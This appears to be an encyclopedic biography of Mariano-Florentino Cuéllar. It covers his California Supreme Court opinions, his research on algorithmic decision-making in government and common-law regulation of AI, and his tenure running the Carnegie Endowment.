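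Hassell had deliberately left Yelp out of the lawsuit, as her lawyer later conceded. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Yelp would have used it to get itself dismissed from the case.

Yelp won in the California Supreme Court's *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), but no opinion had a majority. Cantil-Sakauye and two colleagues held that ordering a website to remove a review treats the site as the review's publisher, which section 230 forbids. Kruger cast the fourth vote for Yelp, mainly because a court can't normally bind a company that has had no chance to defend itself. She agreed that section 230 protected Yelp on these facts, but did not rule out such orders in other cases. Goldman (2018) wrote in *The California Supreme Court Didn’t Ruin Section 230 (Today)* that the split left the decision's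 long-term effect unclear.

Cuéllar read section 230 more narrowly. The statute bars lawsuits against websites and stops states from imposing "liability" on them for users' posts. Hassell had sued only Bird, and only Bird owed damages. Cuéllar took "liability" to mean a legal or financial obligation of the kind that follows from a lawsuit, and argued that this did not include a duty not to help someone defy a court order. California courts had long applied injunctions to people who knew about them and helped the defendant break them, and he saw no sign that Congress had meant to exempt websites.

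He was also concerned that a false statement could stay online indefinitely if its author ignored the court, disappeared or died and the website refused to act. He mentioned revenge porn as well as defamation, and wrote that online freedom "is not so fragile" that it depends on leaving victims without a remedy.

Liu would have simply enforced the order, but Cuéllar thought the trial judge hadn't made clear enough findings that Yelp had helped Bird, according to the opinion. *California Supreme Court reverses order compelling Yelp to comply with order*, a post by Paul Alan Levy, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes the same difference between the two dissents. Cuéllar wanted a website to have notice of the order, and a chance to take part in the case if its earlier conduct was going to count against it.

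The plurality answered Cuéllar convincingly that if plaintiffs could avoid section 230 by suing only the user, they would have a reason to keep the website out of the case until they had won. A user who doesn't appear in court can't test their evidence. Bird later told the Supreme Court that she had written the first review but not the one by "J.D." that the judge had attributed to her. Cuéllar's safeguards would have helped Yelp, but it is less clear how they would have protected a reviewer whom Hassell had wrongly identified.

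Cuéllar was in the minority in both *Buza* and *Hassell*. In each case he gave a lot of weight to what a new technology made possible, and he was willing to limit whoever controlled it, which was the state in *Buza* and a company in *Hassell*.

### The powers of governors, voters and agencies

Cuéllar was more accommodating in his majority opinions on government. *United Auburn Indian Community v. Newsom* (2020) concerned a casino that the Enterprise Rancheria, a tribe, wanted to build in Yuba County. Federal law generally prohibits casinos on land that the government took into trust for a tribe after October 1988. The Secretary of the Interior can make an exception, but only if the state's governor agrees. Brown agreed, and United Auburn, which owned a casino in a neighbouring county, sued on the ground that nothing in California law let a governor do this alone.

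The court sided with the governor, 5–2. Cuéllar acknowledged that no California law expressly granted the power, but he inferred it from the governor's authority to negotiate gambling agreements with tribes and from the historical role of California governors in similar dealings with the federal government. The legislature could still restrict the power. Cantil-Sakauye and Ming Chin dissented because they thought the governor needed clearer authority.

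He also interpreted voters' powers broadly in *California Cannabis Coalition v. City of Upland* (2017). California's constitution requires local governments to put general taxes to a vote at a regular election. Cuéllar, writing for five justices, held that this requirement didn't apply to a tax that citizens had proposed by petition. Brown's appointees did not act as a bloc in this case, since Liu and Kruger disagreed with much of his reasoning.

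Cuéllar didn't always defer to voters. Proposition 66, which they narrowly approved in 2016, set a five-year deadline for courts to finish death penalty appeals. In *Briggs v. Brown* (2017), the majority upheld the deadline by reading it as a goal with no penalty for missing it. Cuéllar objected that this wasn't what voters had been told they were passing. He would have read the deadline as binding and struck it down as an intrusion on the courts.

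Cuéllar was the only one of the seven justices to dissent in *Cleveland National Forest Foundation v. San Diego Association of Governments* (2017). Environmental groups had challenged a regional transport plan that ran to 2050, the year by which a governor's order aimed to cut the state's greenhouse gas emissions to 80% below their 1990 level. The majority held that the agency hadn't abused its discretion when it declined to measure the plan against that target. Cuéllar thought the agency's environmental report had failed to inform the public because it obscured how far the plan would leave the region from the target.

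*In re Humphrey* (2021) was Cuéllar's most important opinion on individual rights, and all his colleagues joined it. Prosecutors accused Kenneth Humphrey, a retired shipyard worker in his sixties, of robbing an elderly neighbour of $7 and a bottle of cologne. A judge set bail at $600,000 and later reduced it to $350,000, which Humphrey still could not afford.

Cuéllar held that a judge can't keep someone in jail solely because the person is too poor to pay. In effect, the judge has to go through these steps:

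1. Consider whether conditions without money, such as electronic monitoring or regular check-ins, would protect the public and bring the defendant back to court.
2. If money bail seems necessary, find out how much the defendant can afford.
3. Order detention only if there is clear and convincing evidence that nothing less restrictive would be enough.

The decision came four months after voters had rejected a law that would have abolished money bail. Cuéllar kept the bail system but changed how judges could use it. He did not resolve a dispute about which crimes allow a judge to refuse release altogether. The narrower ruling probably made it easier for the justices to agree unanimously, since they did not have to choose a replacement for bail.

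### When businesses have to pay

In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), Cuéllar extended liability further than most courts in other states had. A pregnant woman took a generic version of terbutaline, an asthma drug that doctors also used to delay early labour. Her twins later developed neurological problems, and the family blamed the drug. Novartis hadn't made the pills. It had owned the brand-name version, Brethine, but sold the rights in 2001, about six years before she took the generic.

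Federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same warnings as the brand-name one, so the generic's maker can't improve them on its own. Cuéllar reasoned that the brand-name company owes a duty of care to patients who take the generic, because it controls the warnings and can foresee that they will reach those patients. All seven justices agreed, but they split 4–3 over whether Novartis could still be responsible after it had sold its rights to the drug. Cuéllar and the majority said it could, for failings from when it owned the drug. Carol Corrigan and the other dissenters thought this went too far, because Novartis could no longer change the label. The ruling only let the family's case go ahead, and they would still have had to prove that the drug caused the injuries.

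In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), Cuéllar limited when businesses can recover lost income. A gas storage site at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, had leaked for almost four months from October 2015. Thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses lost customers. Several businesses sued the gas company for lost income, although the leak hadn't damaged their property or injured them.

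Cuéllar, writing for a unanimous court, held that the businesses couldn't recover. He didn't doubt that their losses were real or foreseeable, but he saw no clear place to limit liability. A shop that loses customers buys less from its suppliers, who lose money in turn, and any boundary a court drew on a map would be arbitrary. California law makes an exception when the defendant's dealings were meant to affect a particular plaintiff, such as a restaurant whose builder finishes late, but the gas company had no such relationship with these businesses.

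The two decisions are compatible. Patients who took terbutaline were an identifiable group who suffered physical harm, and one company had controlled the warnings. The businesses near Aliso Canyon had only financial losses, and there was no obvious limit on who could claim such losses. At the time, Cuéllar was considering similar questions in an academic article on how judge-made law might apply to AI.

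In *De La Torre v. CashCall* (2018), borrowers complained of annual interest of around 100% on loans of just over $2,500. The legislature hadn't capped interest rates on loans of that size, but Cuéllar held, again for a unanimous court, that a judge could still find a rate so harsh as to be unlawful. He warned judges to be cautious and to consider the borrower's circumstances and the lender's risk, because high rates aren't always unfair.

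### What kind of judge he was

Cuéllar deferred to officials when another elected body could correct them, as in *United Auburn*, but wanted much better reasons when the government took something that a person couldn't easily get back, such as liberty or genetic privacy. In *Buza* and the San Diego case, he read the official justifications closely and complained about missing facts, as one might expect from a scholar who had spent years studying how agencies behave.

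He was also usually less combative than his famous dissents suggest. For July 2018 to February 2019, the Daily Journal lists nine opinions that he wrote for the court and one dissent, *Hassell*. Those eight months are a small sample, and the count leaves out cases in which he joined another justice's dissent without writing his own. But the count suggests that he mostly wrote for colleagues who agreed with him or whom he had persuaded.

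That is some evidence that he could build agreement. *Humphrey* is the best example, because money bail was politically contentious and two of the justices who joined him were Republican appointees. The evidence is limited, though, because the court was often unanimous whoever wrote the opinion, and its practice of circulating drafts before argument helped every justice find common ground. His colleagues also had to reach a decision, unlike people negotiating with a government.

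### Interpreters and language access

Outside his cases, Cuéllar's main project was to make the courts usable for people who don't speak English well. Almost seven million Californians had limited English, and the state's residents spoke more than 200 languages. Criminal defendants had a constitutional right to an interpreter, but people in eviction, custody and other civil cases often had to bring a friend or relative, sometimes a child, to translate.

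A state law that took effect in January 2015 allowed courts to provide free interpreters in all civil cases, starting with the most urgent, such as domestic violence cases. The same month, the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, adopted a plan with 75 recommendations. Cantil-Sakauye put Cuéllar in charge of the task force to carry it out. He spoke Spanish and had grown up on both sides of the Mexican border, so he knew language barriers first-hand.

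Most of this was administrative work. The task force had to seek money from the legislature, find out which languages each court needed, translate forms and signs, and persuade trial courts in 58 counties to change how they worked. It couldn't supply interpreters where there weren't enough. As a partial solution, courts in Merced, Sacramento and Ventura counties tried letting interpreters work by video in 2018. Many interpreters disliked the idea because they feared mistakes and the loss of in-person work.

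The courts expanded free interpreting in civil cases during these years, although interpreter shortages continued, particularly in less common languages. The new law and extra state funding accounted for much of the improvement, so it is hard to tell how much Cuéllar contributed as chairman. He left the bench at the end of October 2021, with more than five years of his term remaining, to run the Carnegie Endowment.

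## His research on AI, courts and government agencies, 2016 to 2022

Cuéllar did most of his early research on AI while he was a judge and still teaching part-time at Stanford. Between 2016 and 2022 he published on government agencies that let software make decisions, on what courts could do about AI, and on how companies might react to regulation. This work all appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the systems he wrote about mostly classified, scored or predicted things, for example to decide which benefit claims to pay.

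### When software makes official decisions

In 2016 Cuéllar circulated a paper, "Cyberdelegation and the Administrative State". "Cyberdelegation" is his word for an agency's reliance on computer programs to make government decisions. He presented the argument at a University of Pennsylvania dinner and condensed it into four short essays, which The Regulatory Review introduced in *Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative State* (December 2016). The paper became a chapter in *Administrative Law from the Inside Out* (2017), a collection edited by Parrillo on the work of Jerry Mashaw, a Yale scholar of how bureaucracies treat individuals.

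He expected the change to start small. In the opening essay, The Regulatory Review's *Machines as Bureaucrats*, he imagined "sleek black boxes" that first help judges with disability claims. As the boxes improve, they replace supervisors, then division heads, and finally agency heads.

His main example was already in use. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays veterans for disabilities connected with their service, and the amount depends on a percentage rating. The department had introduced software to speed up the ratings. A claim went roughly like this:

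1. An official called a rater entered the evidence about the veteran's condition.
2. The program calculated a rating.
3. The rater accepted the rating or overrode it. The system flagged overrides to a supervisor.
4. The veteran received the decision and could appeal.

The program was faster than the old method, but it couldn't tell when a veteran was exaggerating, and it consistently gave higher ratings than human raters had. Bailey (2016) reported in *Robo-Bureaucrats*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, that raters overrode it in less than 2% of the 1.4 million decisions they made in 2014. Managers wanted quick approvals and pressed raters to accept the program's answers, so raters had little reason to override it. The low override rate could also mean that the software was usually right, so it doesn't show how often raters would have disagreed if they had felt free to.

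Cuéllar thought a system like this made it harder to give reasons for a decision. A rater can explain why she believed one veteran and doubted another. A simple program can show the rules it followed, but one that has learned patterns from data often can't produce an explanation that people understand. In *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks* (The Regulatory Review, 2016), he warned that responsibility would also blur between an agency's leaders and whoever or whatever had designed the software.

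Court review might not help much. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), a dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards, the US Supreme Court declined to examine how the Secretary of Agriculture had reached his decision. Courts have since presumed that officials do their jobs properly, so a judge might never learn that an official had simply accepted a program's answer. Social Security has a newer version of the problem. Its disability examiners must use eCAT, a program that takes them through a series of screens and produces the official explanation of their decision. Tech Policy Press' *When government algorithms quietly become rules* points out that if the software leaves out a line of analysis, so does the record, and a court has no reason to ask about it.

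Cuéllar had other worries. Legislators might agree that food should be safe at a reasonable cost, but a program needs an exact trade-off between safety and money. Programmers might also remove human "biases" that serve a purpose. For example, people give more weight to one person's story than to statistics, and he thought this habit might be part of empathy. He also worried that hackers could attack the systems and that agencies would find it expensive to replace experts they had let go.

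He proposed fairly modest remedies. In *Deciding Whether Software Will Eat the Bureaucracy*, published in The Regulatory Review, he suggested that courts reconsider the presumption in *Morgan* and make sure that identifiable officials had understood the risks of the tools they used. Courts already strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", which usually means badly reasoned. He wanted them also to check that an agency's stated reasons matched the method it had actually used. He acknowledged that this would raise difficult questions about how much evidence people suing an agency could demand.

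The most thorough reply was *Regulating by Robot* (2017), by Cary Coglianese, who directed the Penn programme that had hosted Cuéllar's talk, and David Lehr. They adopted the word "cyberdelegation" and argued that the practice was usually lawful. Congress can give power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and courts have accepted principles as vague as "the public interest". A machine-learning system needs a precise mathematical goal to work, so it should pass this test easily. Courts object to Congress giving power to private companies because companies have their own interests, but an algorithm has none, and officials can overrule it or turn it off. They compared the algorithm to a thermometer that food inspectors use to decide how to store fish.

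They similarly concluded that an accurate algorithm used in benefits cases could do well on the test of fair procedure from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Social Security disability case. Under that test, courts weigh three things: what the claimant stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government.

This is convincing as constitutional law, but Cuéllar was mostly asking whether people would still be in control in practice. The VA's raters could overrule the program but hardly ever did. The program also did more than a thermometer does, because its design determined how much to trust what veterans said about their symptoms. Coglianese and Lehr accepted that officials might be unable to supervise a very fast system while it ran. They also agreed with Cuéllar that it is hard to enforce a distinction between software that supports a decision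 and software that makes it.

A harder objection for him is that human officials are often inconsistent and opaque too. Cuéllar admitted that the existing system was no "deliberative panacea". Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, traces the problem back to 1887 and argues that technology forces agencies to become more sophisticated, which makes them harder for courts and Congress to understand. If that is right, the problem Cuéllar identified was a new form of an old one.

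### Counting the government's AI

Nobody had a good estimate of how much AI federal agencies were using. The Administrative Conference, on whose council Cuéllar had served, commissioned a study from him, David Engstrom and Daniel Ho of Stanford, and Catherine Sharkey of New York University. The study covered government uses of AI outside criminal justice. Engstrom told Federal News Network that the debate over government AI had concentrated on criminal justice, where courts were using software to assess defendants' risk.

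Thirty Stanford students in law, computer science and engineering and five NYU law students helped with the research, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). They took part in Administering by Algorithm, a Stanford policy lab in spring 2019 that is the best-documented example of Cuéllar's work with Stanford students on AI. He and the other three authors were the principal advisers.

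The team searched public sources for uses of AI at 142 of the larger civilian departments, agencies and sub-agencies, then studied several of them in detail. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) reported that 64 of the 142, or 45%, had at least experimented with AI, with 157 uses in all. Agencies were using AI to choose whom to investigate, handle claims, monitor risks, analyse complaints and answer the public's questions.

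Bell (2021) describes two of the systems in more detail. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, software helped staff look for signs of insider trading. An official reviewed its output before the agency asked brokers for trading records. The Social Security Administration tried to group similar disability claims so that one judge could decide them together. It also estimated each claim's chance of success and used the estimates to help decide which claims to handle first. In principle, this affected only when a claimant got an answer, and a person still decided the claim, but the timing matters a good deal to someone who can't work and is waiting for money.

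The team's computer scientists rated only about an eighth of the tools as highly sophisticated. Agencies had built slightly more than half of the tools themselves. *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government*, a short summary by Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020), called government AI "uneven at best, and problematic and perhaps dangerous at worst". It also said that many of the best tools had come from public-spirited technologists inside the agencies.

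The authors therefore wanted agencies to hire more technical staff. They also wanted people to be able to challenge decisions that software had influenced, and warned that wealthy companies might learn to game the systems. Their most specific idea was for agencies to have officials decide a random sample of cases without the software, then compare the results. Engstrom and Ho (2020) developed this proposal in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* and called it prospective benchmarking.

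The VA would have run the test by giving some claims to raters who couldn't see the program's answer. It would have learned how much more generous the software was than the raters, and how often they disagreed with it when they weren't pressed to agree. It wouldn't have learned who was right, because the raters could have been too strict. An agency would also have to keep paying and training people to decide cases by hand, though that would help with Cuéllar's worry about lost expertise.

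The count relies on public sources, so it misses projects that agencies don't advertise, and it gives a small pilot the same weight as a system that affects a million claims. Calo and Citron (2021) make a deeper criticism in *The Automated Administrative State*. They argue that legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise and can adapt, so an agency that hands its work to software weakens the case for having that power. On this view, better safeguards aren't enough. The strongest answer in *Government by Algorithm* is its finding about in-house tools, since an agency that builds its own software has to understand its own work. But in-house tools account for only about half of the uses the team found.

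Federal use of AI has grown a lot since then. The VA alone listed 367 uses in its 2025 inventory, according to Government Executive (2026), more than twice as many as the 2020 study found across the whole government. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because agencies now have to report their own uses. Twenty-eight of the VA's uses were for processing benefits, and most of those were not yet in operation. One already in operation, Automated Decision Support, automates part of the work on claims. A VA official told Congress that the average claim took 81 days, down from 141 in January 2025. These figures don't show how much of the drop came from AI, or whether decisions became more accurate.

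### Judges as regulators of AI

Cuéllar gave the keynote at a Columbia Law Review symposium on 5 April 2019. The organisers started from the premise, stated in Columbia University's *Columbia Law Review Symposium 2019* (2019), that legislators had done so little about AI that courts would have to address it first. The review published his talk that November.

In his 2019 essay *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Cuéllar argued that the United States already regulated AI through the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case on injuries, contracts and property. If a self-driving car hits someone, a court can ask whether the maker took reasonable care, even if no legislature has mentioned self-driving cars. A court can also refuse to enforce a contract if an AI sales pitch was designed to overwhelm the buyer's judgment. He thought people in Silicon Valley in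 particular tended to forget this and imagine that the market had no rules if there were no AI statutes.

"Reasonable care" is hard to apply to a machine that nobody can question. Cuéllar's answer was a standard he called "relational non-arbitrariness", which he admitted was a mouthful. It asks:

1. whether there is some basis for defending the decision as more than arbitrary;
2. whether the system gives the people using it a sense of how complex the analysis was and which values were in conflict;
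3. whether those involved or affected can go on discussing the decision.

He tested this on *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a Wisconsin judge had consulted a risk score before sentencing the defendant. Neither of them knew how the software had produced the score. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult such scores as long as a written warning came with them. Cuéllar understood the court's practical concerns but doubted that a warning would lead to any real discussion of the algorithm's design or data. He also saw a danger in systems that learn to produce whatever explanation a reviewer is likely to accept.

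He suggested that a company that used explainable systems and let auditors check them might deserve a presumption in court that it had taken care, which the injured person could try to rebut. A hospital or an engineering firm might also act reasonably by limiting its use of AI, even if its competitors did not. Relying on AI can be sensible for one firm but dangerous if every firm does it, because people may lose the skills they need when the software fails.

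The essay described two possible futures. In one, AI improved gradually and life stayed much the same. In the other, within a decade or two, machines wrote much of what people read, some people became deeply attached to them, and work became unrecognizable. Cuéllar thought the outcome depended partly on whether software could carry on an ordinary human conversation. Software could do this within about four years, much sooner than his cautious wording suggested.

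Cuéllar thanked several AI researchers for conversations, including Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief executive. So the two were discussing AI more than six years before Cuéllar joined Anthropic.

The main objection to relying on courts is that they usually act only after someone has been hurt, and only if that person sues. Companies can settle quietly, judges in different states can disagree, and a small harm to each of a million people may never be worth a lawsuit. Congress can also take a question away from state courts, as it largely did for websites with the law at issue in *Hassell*. Cuéllar replied that the common law is a backstop and that some problems may justify regulation by agencies. He also opposed displacing injury law in the name of innovation while judges were still learning about the technology. *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development* (Pasquale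 2019), from the same symposium, called for both judges and regulators to start setting limits early in AI's development.

Cuéllar was right about the state of the law. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the most advanced AI is so weakly regulated before its release that tort law largely governs it for now. That makes the courts important, but it doesn't show that they govern AI well.

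### Democratic regulation, with Aziz Huq

On 31 January 2022, soon after Cuéllar left the bench, he and Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, published the essay *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. It contains one of the better arguments against leaving AI to the courts. Cuéllar and Huq argued that regulators should look at the whole system around an algorithm, including the staff, the screens people see and the chances to appeal. They also thought it was usually more useful to ask what policy the system carries out than whether it violates someone's rights.

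Their example was MiDAS, which Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment claims. It wrongly flagged about 40,000 people for fraud. The code was partly to blame, but the state also gave claimants little room to explain themselves and for years had just 12 employees to sort out fraud allegations, so for many people the accusations were final in practice. Cuéllar and Huq connected this with the governor's wish to cut spending on benefits, and worried that officials might choose opaque software because it hides an unpopular policy.

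Cuéllar and Huq doubted that rights were the best tool for such cases because a change for one person affects many others. If a state adjusts a fraud detector to catch more cheats, it will usually accuse more honest people too. A judge hearing one person's claim can't easily see that trade-off or tell whether the system fails often. This reasoning is in tension with the 2019 essay but doesn't contradict it outright, because they still expected courts to deal with AI alongside agencies, attorneys general and governors. They thought a single AI regulator was impractical because so many institutions would use AI for such different purposes.

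One objection is that claimants defeated MiDAS in court by asserting their right to due process. People wrongly accused of fraud may not be able to wait for voters to choose a better policy. Cuéllar had also relied heavily on a constitutional right to privacy in his *Buza* dissent. He and Huq acknowledged the legal victory but replied that it didn't address the decision to save money in this way. Their reply seems right, but it is an argument for using both approaches.

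The constitution can also hinder democratic regulation. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment could make it harder to license AI models or keep AI research secret. Cuéllar and Huq raised a more philosophical difficulty, that AI may shape what voters want, for instance through what they see on social media. They had no complete solution, but they didn't think this was a reason to give up, and wrote that democracies that succeed do so by "muddling through".

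That spring, Cuéllar and Huq returned to cyberdelegation in a companion essay, *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (2022), and examined the benefits and risks of letting algorithms define legal rules or guide how officials apply them. They thought it almost certain that regulators or regulated businesses would use such tools.

### An experiment with managers

Cuéllar also studied how the prospect of regulation affects companies. With Benjamin Larsen, Yong Suk Lee and Michael Webb, he ran an online experiment on more than a thousand managers in the United States. The journal article appeared online on 23 April 2022 and in print in March 2024.

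The researchers randomly assigned managers to read about different kinds of regulation, including a general AI law like one then before Congress, rules from the agency responsible for the manager's industry, existing law such as liability for injuries, and data privacy law. They then asked how important the managers considered labour, bias, safety, privacy and transparency. They also asked about plans to adopt AI, according to Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices*. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups' answers should come from the information.

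| Outcome | Effect of reading about regulation |
|---|---|
| Importance of safety, privacy, bias and transparency | Higher |
| Intention to adopt AI | Lower |
| Planned spending on AI strategy, including ethics | Higher |
| Planned spending on staff training and AI software | Lower |

In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) described a trade-off. Managers who received information about AI regulation reported greater concern about four of five ethical issues, all except labour, but wanted to use less AI. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so a legislator can't tell from it whether a law would delay a few projects or many.

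The experiment measured what managers said shortly after reading a text. Some may have mentioned safety more because the text had just brought it up, and a manager who is wary in a survey may still buy the software when a competitor does. A real law also comes with deadlines, penalties and legal advice, any of which could change the result. The managers also answered before chatbots gave most of them a reason to use AI at work. The study is decent evidence that talk of regulation changes priorities, but weak evidence of how much AI a company would actually give up.

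Less adoption isn't necessarily a bad result. A regulator would want a company to drop a biased hiring tool but not a useful medical tool, and the survey couldn't distinguish between the two cases.

### The National Academies committee

According to Stanford Law School, Cuéllar also joined a committee on the social and ethical implications of computing research at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In its 2022 report, *Fostering Responsible Computing Research*, the committee urged researchers and their funders to consider a project's possible harms from the start and to bring in social scientists and ethicists early. Cuéllar's own papers mostly dealt with a later stage, when an agency or company had already decided to use a technology.

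The philosopher Seth Lazar was also on the committee. He and Cuéllar later wrote *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025), about how AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, affect democracy.

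## President of the Carnegie Endowment, 2021 to 2026

### How he got the job

The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie founded the Carnegie Endowment in 1910 with a gift of $10 million, hoping it would help abolish war. By 2025 it had about 250 employees, who published research, advised officials and supported diplomacy.

Cuéllar's chance to run the Carnegie Endowment came when its president, William Burns, left to lead the CIA. Burns, a former ambassador to Russia and deputy secretary of state, had become Carnegie's ninth president in February 2015. His predecessor, Jessica Mathews, had held the post for 18 years, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *William J. Burns Named Next Carnegie President* (2014). Joe Biden picked Burns for the CIA on 11 January 2021, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Burns took the oath on 19 March, according to *The Hon. William J. Burns*, a profile by INSA, an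 association of intelligence professionals.

Carnegie then went more than seven months without a permanent president. Its board announced Cuéllar's appointment that September, and he started in November. Unlike Burns, he had never been a diplomat. His closest preparation was running Stanford's institute for international studies for a year and a half. Penny Pritzker, the board's chair and Barack Obama's former commerce secretary, praised the choice. So did Robert Zoellick, a board member who had been George W. Bush's trade representative and then president of the World Bank.

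In the Carnegie Endowment's announcement, Cuéllar said he wanted to work on climate change, mass migration, competition between great powers, and the effects of new technology on governments and geopolitics. He also planned to reopen a West Coast office, this time in Silicon Valley.

### What a Carnegie president controls

Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy. Its scholars publish under their own names and can disagree with each other or with the president. Cuéllar therefore couldn't announce a Carnegie policy on AI or order his China experts to support one, but he could decide which programmes to start, whom to hire, where to open offices, how to spend its money and which outside projects to join. The board appoints the president and approves the salary.

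Carnegie also reported no lobbying in its tax filing for the year to June 2025, according to Siviq's machine-generated summary, *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. His job at Anthropic is almost the opposite, since he has to win support for one organisation's position.

A report by a Carnegie scholar is therefore poor evidence of what Cuéllar himself believes. The articles he signed are much better evidence, and the budget gives some idea of what he thought important.

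### Offices and programmes

When Cuéllar was chosen, Carnegie had centres in Washington, Moscow, Beirut, Beijing, Brussels and New Delhi. Russia's government closed the Moscow centre in April 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, and Carnegie later set up a Russia Eurasia Center in Berlin. It also opened offices in Singapore, for Carnegie China, and in Palo Alto, for Carnegie California. The Palo Alto office fulfilled a promise Cuéllar made when he was appointed.

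Carnegie's Russia specialists could hardly have kept working in Moscow as before, so their move to Berlin was more a necessity than a strategic choice. They can write freely there, but they have lost everyday contact with Russian officials and academics. The California office was more clearly Cuéllar's own project.

These details come mainly from the Carnegie Endowment's January 2026 announcement of his departure, which is favourable to him, as such announcements usually are. Carnegie credits him with new programmes on climate and global order, more expertise on AI, and a stronger focus on democracy and on India and South Asia. It also says it invested in important subjects "before they dominated the headlines", and claims significant policy impact without naming a law or treaty that resulted.

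The tax filing suggests that AI was a fairly small part of Carnegie's work. In the year to June 2025, its programme on technology and international affairs cost $2.4 million, about 5% of all programme spending. The Europe programme cost $4 million and Carnegie California $1.4 million. Other programmes also worked on AI, so the 5% isn't a full count, but most of Carnegie's money still went on other things. In his letter to supporters in Carnegie's *2024 Annual Report*, Cuéllar discussed clean energy supply chains and the $300 billion climate finance deal reached in Baku. He also listed Silicon Valley alongside Washington, Beijing and Moscow as a place whose decisions Carnegie's scholars would have to explain.

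### Money

Carnegie's financial years end in June, so Cuéllar arrived four months into the 2022 financial year. The figures through 2024 come from ProPublica's *Carnegie Endowment For International Peace*, a database of tax filings, and the 2025 figures come from Siviq.

| Year to June | Spending | Gifts and grants received | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (before Cuéllar) | $38.5 million | $34.5 million | $481.7 million |
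| 2022 | $39.8 million | $33.8 million | $474.3 million |
| 2023 | $47.2 million | $33.0 million | $479.0 million |
| 2024 | $52.6 million | $54.6 million | $526.4 million |
| 2025 | $55.8 million | $29.1 million | $559.4 million |

Spending rose 45% in four years, compared with 13% from 2015 to 2021, roughly Burns's tenure. Prices rose about 20% over those four years, so roughly half of the increase was real growth.

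Fundraising is harder to judge because one large gift can distort a year. Gifts and grants averaged $33 million a year in the last three years before Cuéllar and $39 million from 2023 to 2025, which is about level after inflation. Net assets also roughly kept pace with prices. Cuéllar said when he left that Carnegie was "financially healthy", and the filings support that claim. Carnegie had $602 million in assets in June 2025 and only $43 million in liabilities. But it was already rich when he arrived, after investment gains of more than $120 million on its endowment in the year to June 2021.

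The president's pay rose faster than the budget. Burns received $537,000 before benefits, according to the 2021 filing, and Cuéllar received $838,000, according to the 2025 filing. The board's compensation committee compares the salary with those at other think tanks. Cuéllar's pay was high for a scholar but ordinary for the head of an institution with that much money. Siviq calculates that his total pay exceeded the top officer's at 56% of similar non-profits.

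Outside assessments like these cover bookkeeping and governance. Charity Navigator's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, for instance, gives full marks for listing a website on the tax form. Such assessments can help check Carnegie's claim to be well run, but they don't measure the quality of its research or whether governments used it.

### What Carnegie's scholars found about AI

Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie scholar, studied how China writes its AI rules by examining its regulations on recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and video, and chatbots. He concluded that "information control is a central goal". *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, an essay from the centre-left American think tank Third Way, quotes this line in arguing that China's wish to control information is in tension with its wish to innovate.

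Sheehan's own work was less one-sided than the quotation suggests. The Chinese rules also required labels on synthetic media and gave some protection to workers scheduled by algorithms. He thought American officials could learn from how China built its rules one application at a time, even if they rejected the censorship.

Another project dealt with open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that training produced so that anyone can run and alter the models. Supporters say this spreads innovation. Critics worry that people can strip out the safeguards and that the developer can't take the model back. In 2024 Jon Bateman of Carnegie and a group of experts from both camps, including Cuéllar, published a paper on where they agreed. They found more common ground than the public debate implied, and thought the useful questions were about the risks that particular models added.

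By 2026 some of Carnegie's scholars were writing about countries that don't build advanced AI. In *The AI Divide*, a Foreign Affairs article, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) warned that competition between the United States and China could leave most countries behind. Cuéllar had expressed a more hopeful view just over a year earlier, in a paper he wrote mostly with computer scientists.

### His own writing on AI

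In June 2023 Cuéllar and Sheehan published "AI Is Winning the AI Race" in Foreign Policy. They argued that the United States couldn't define success simply as staying ahead of China. Cuéllar accepted that the competition was real but thought a country could win it and still manage the technology badly. This view is relevant to his later work because AI companies, including Anthropic, often cite American leadership as a reason for policies they want.

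Cuéllar's longest piece of AI writing from the Carnegie years, *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024), came out in December 2024. The paper looks for a position between leaving AI alone and overregulating it. His co-authors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist; John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford who chaired Google's parent company; and David Patterson, a computer scientist. The group interviewed about two dozen people, including Obama, his former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google.

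The paper's economic advice is based on elastic demand. If a product gets cheaper and people buy much more of it, the industry may need more workers even though each one produces more. Programmers became far more productive between 1970 and 2020, yet their number in the United States grew to 11 times what it had been. But people eat only so much food, and American farm jobs fell to a quarter of their 1940 level. The paper therefore recommended that developers aim AI at fields where demand can grow, and start with tedious tasks such as doctors' insurance forms.

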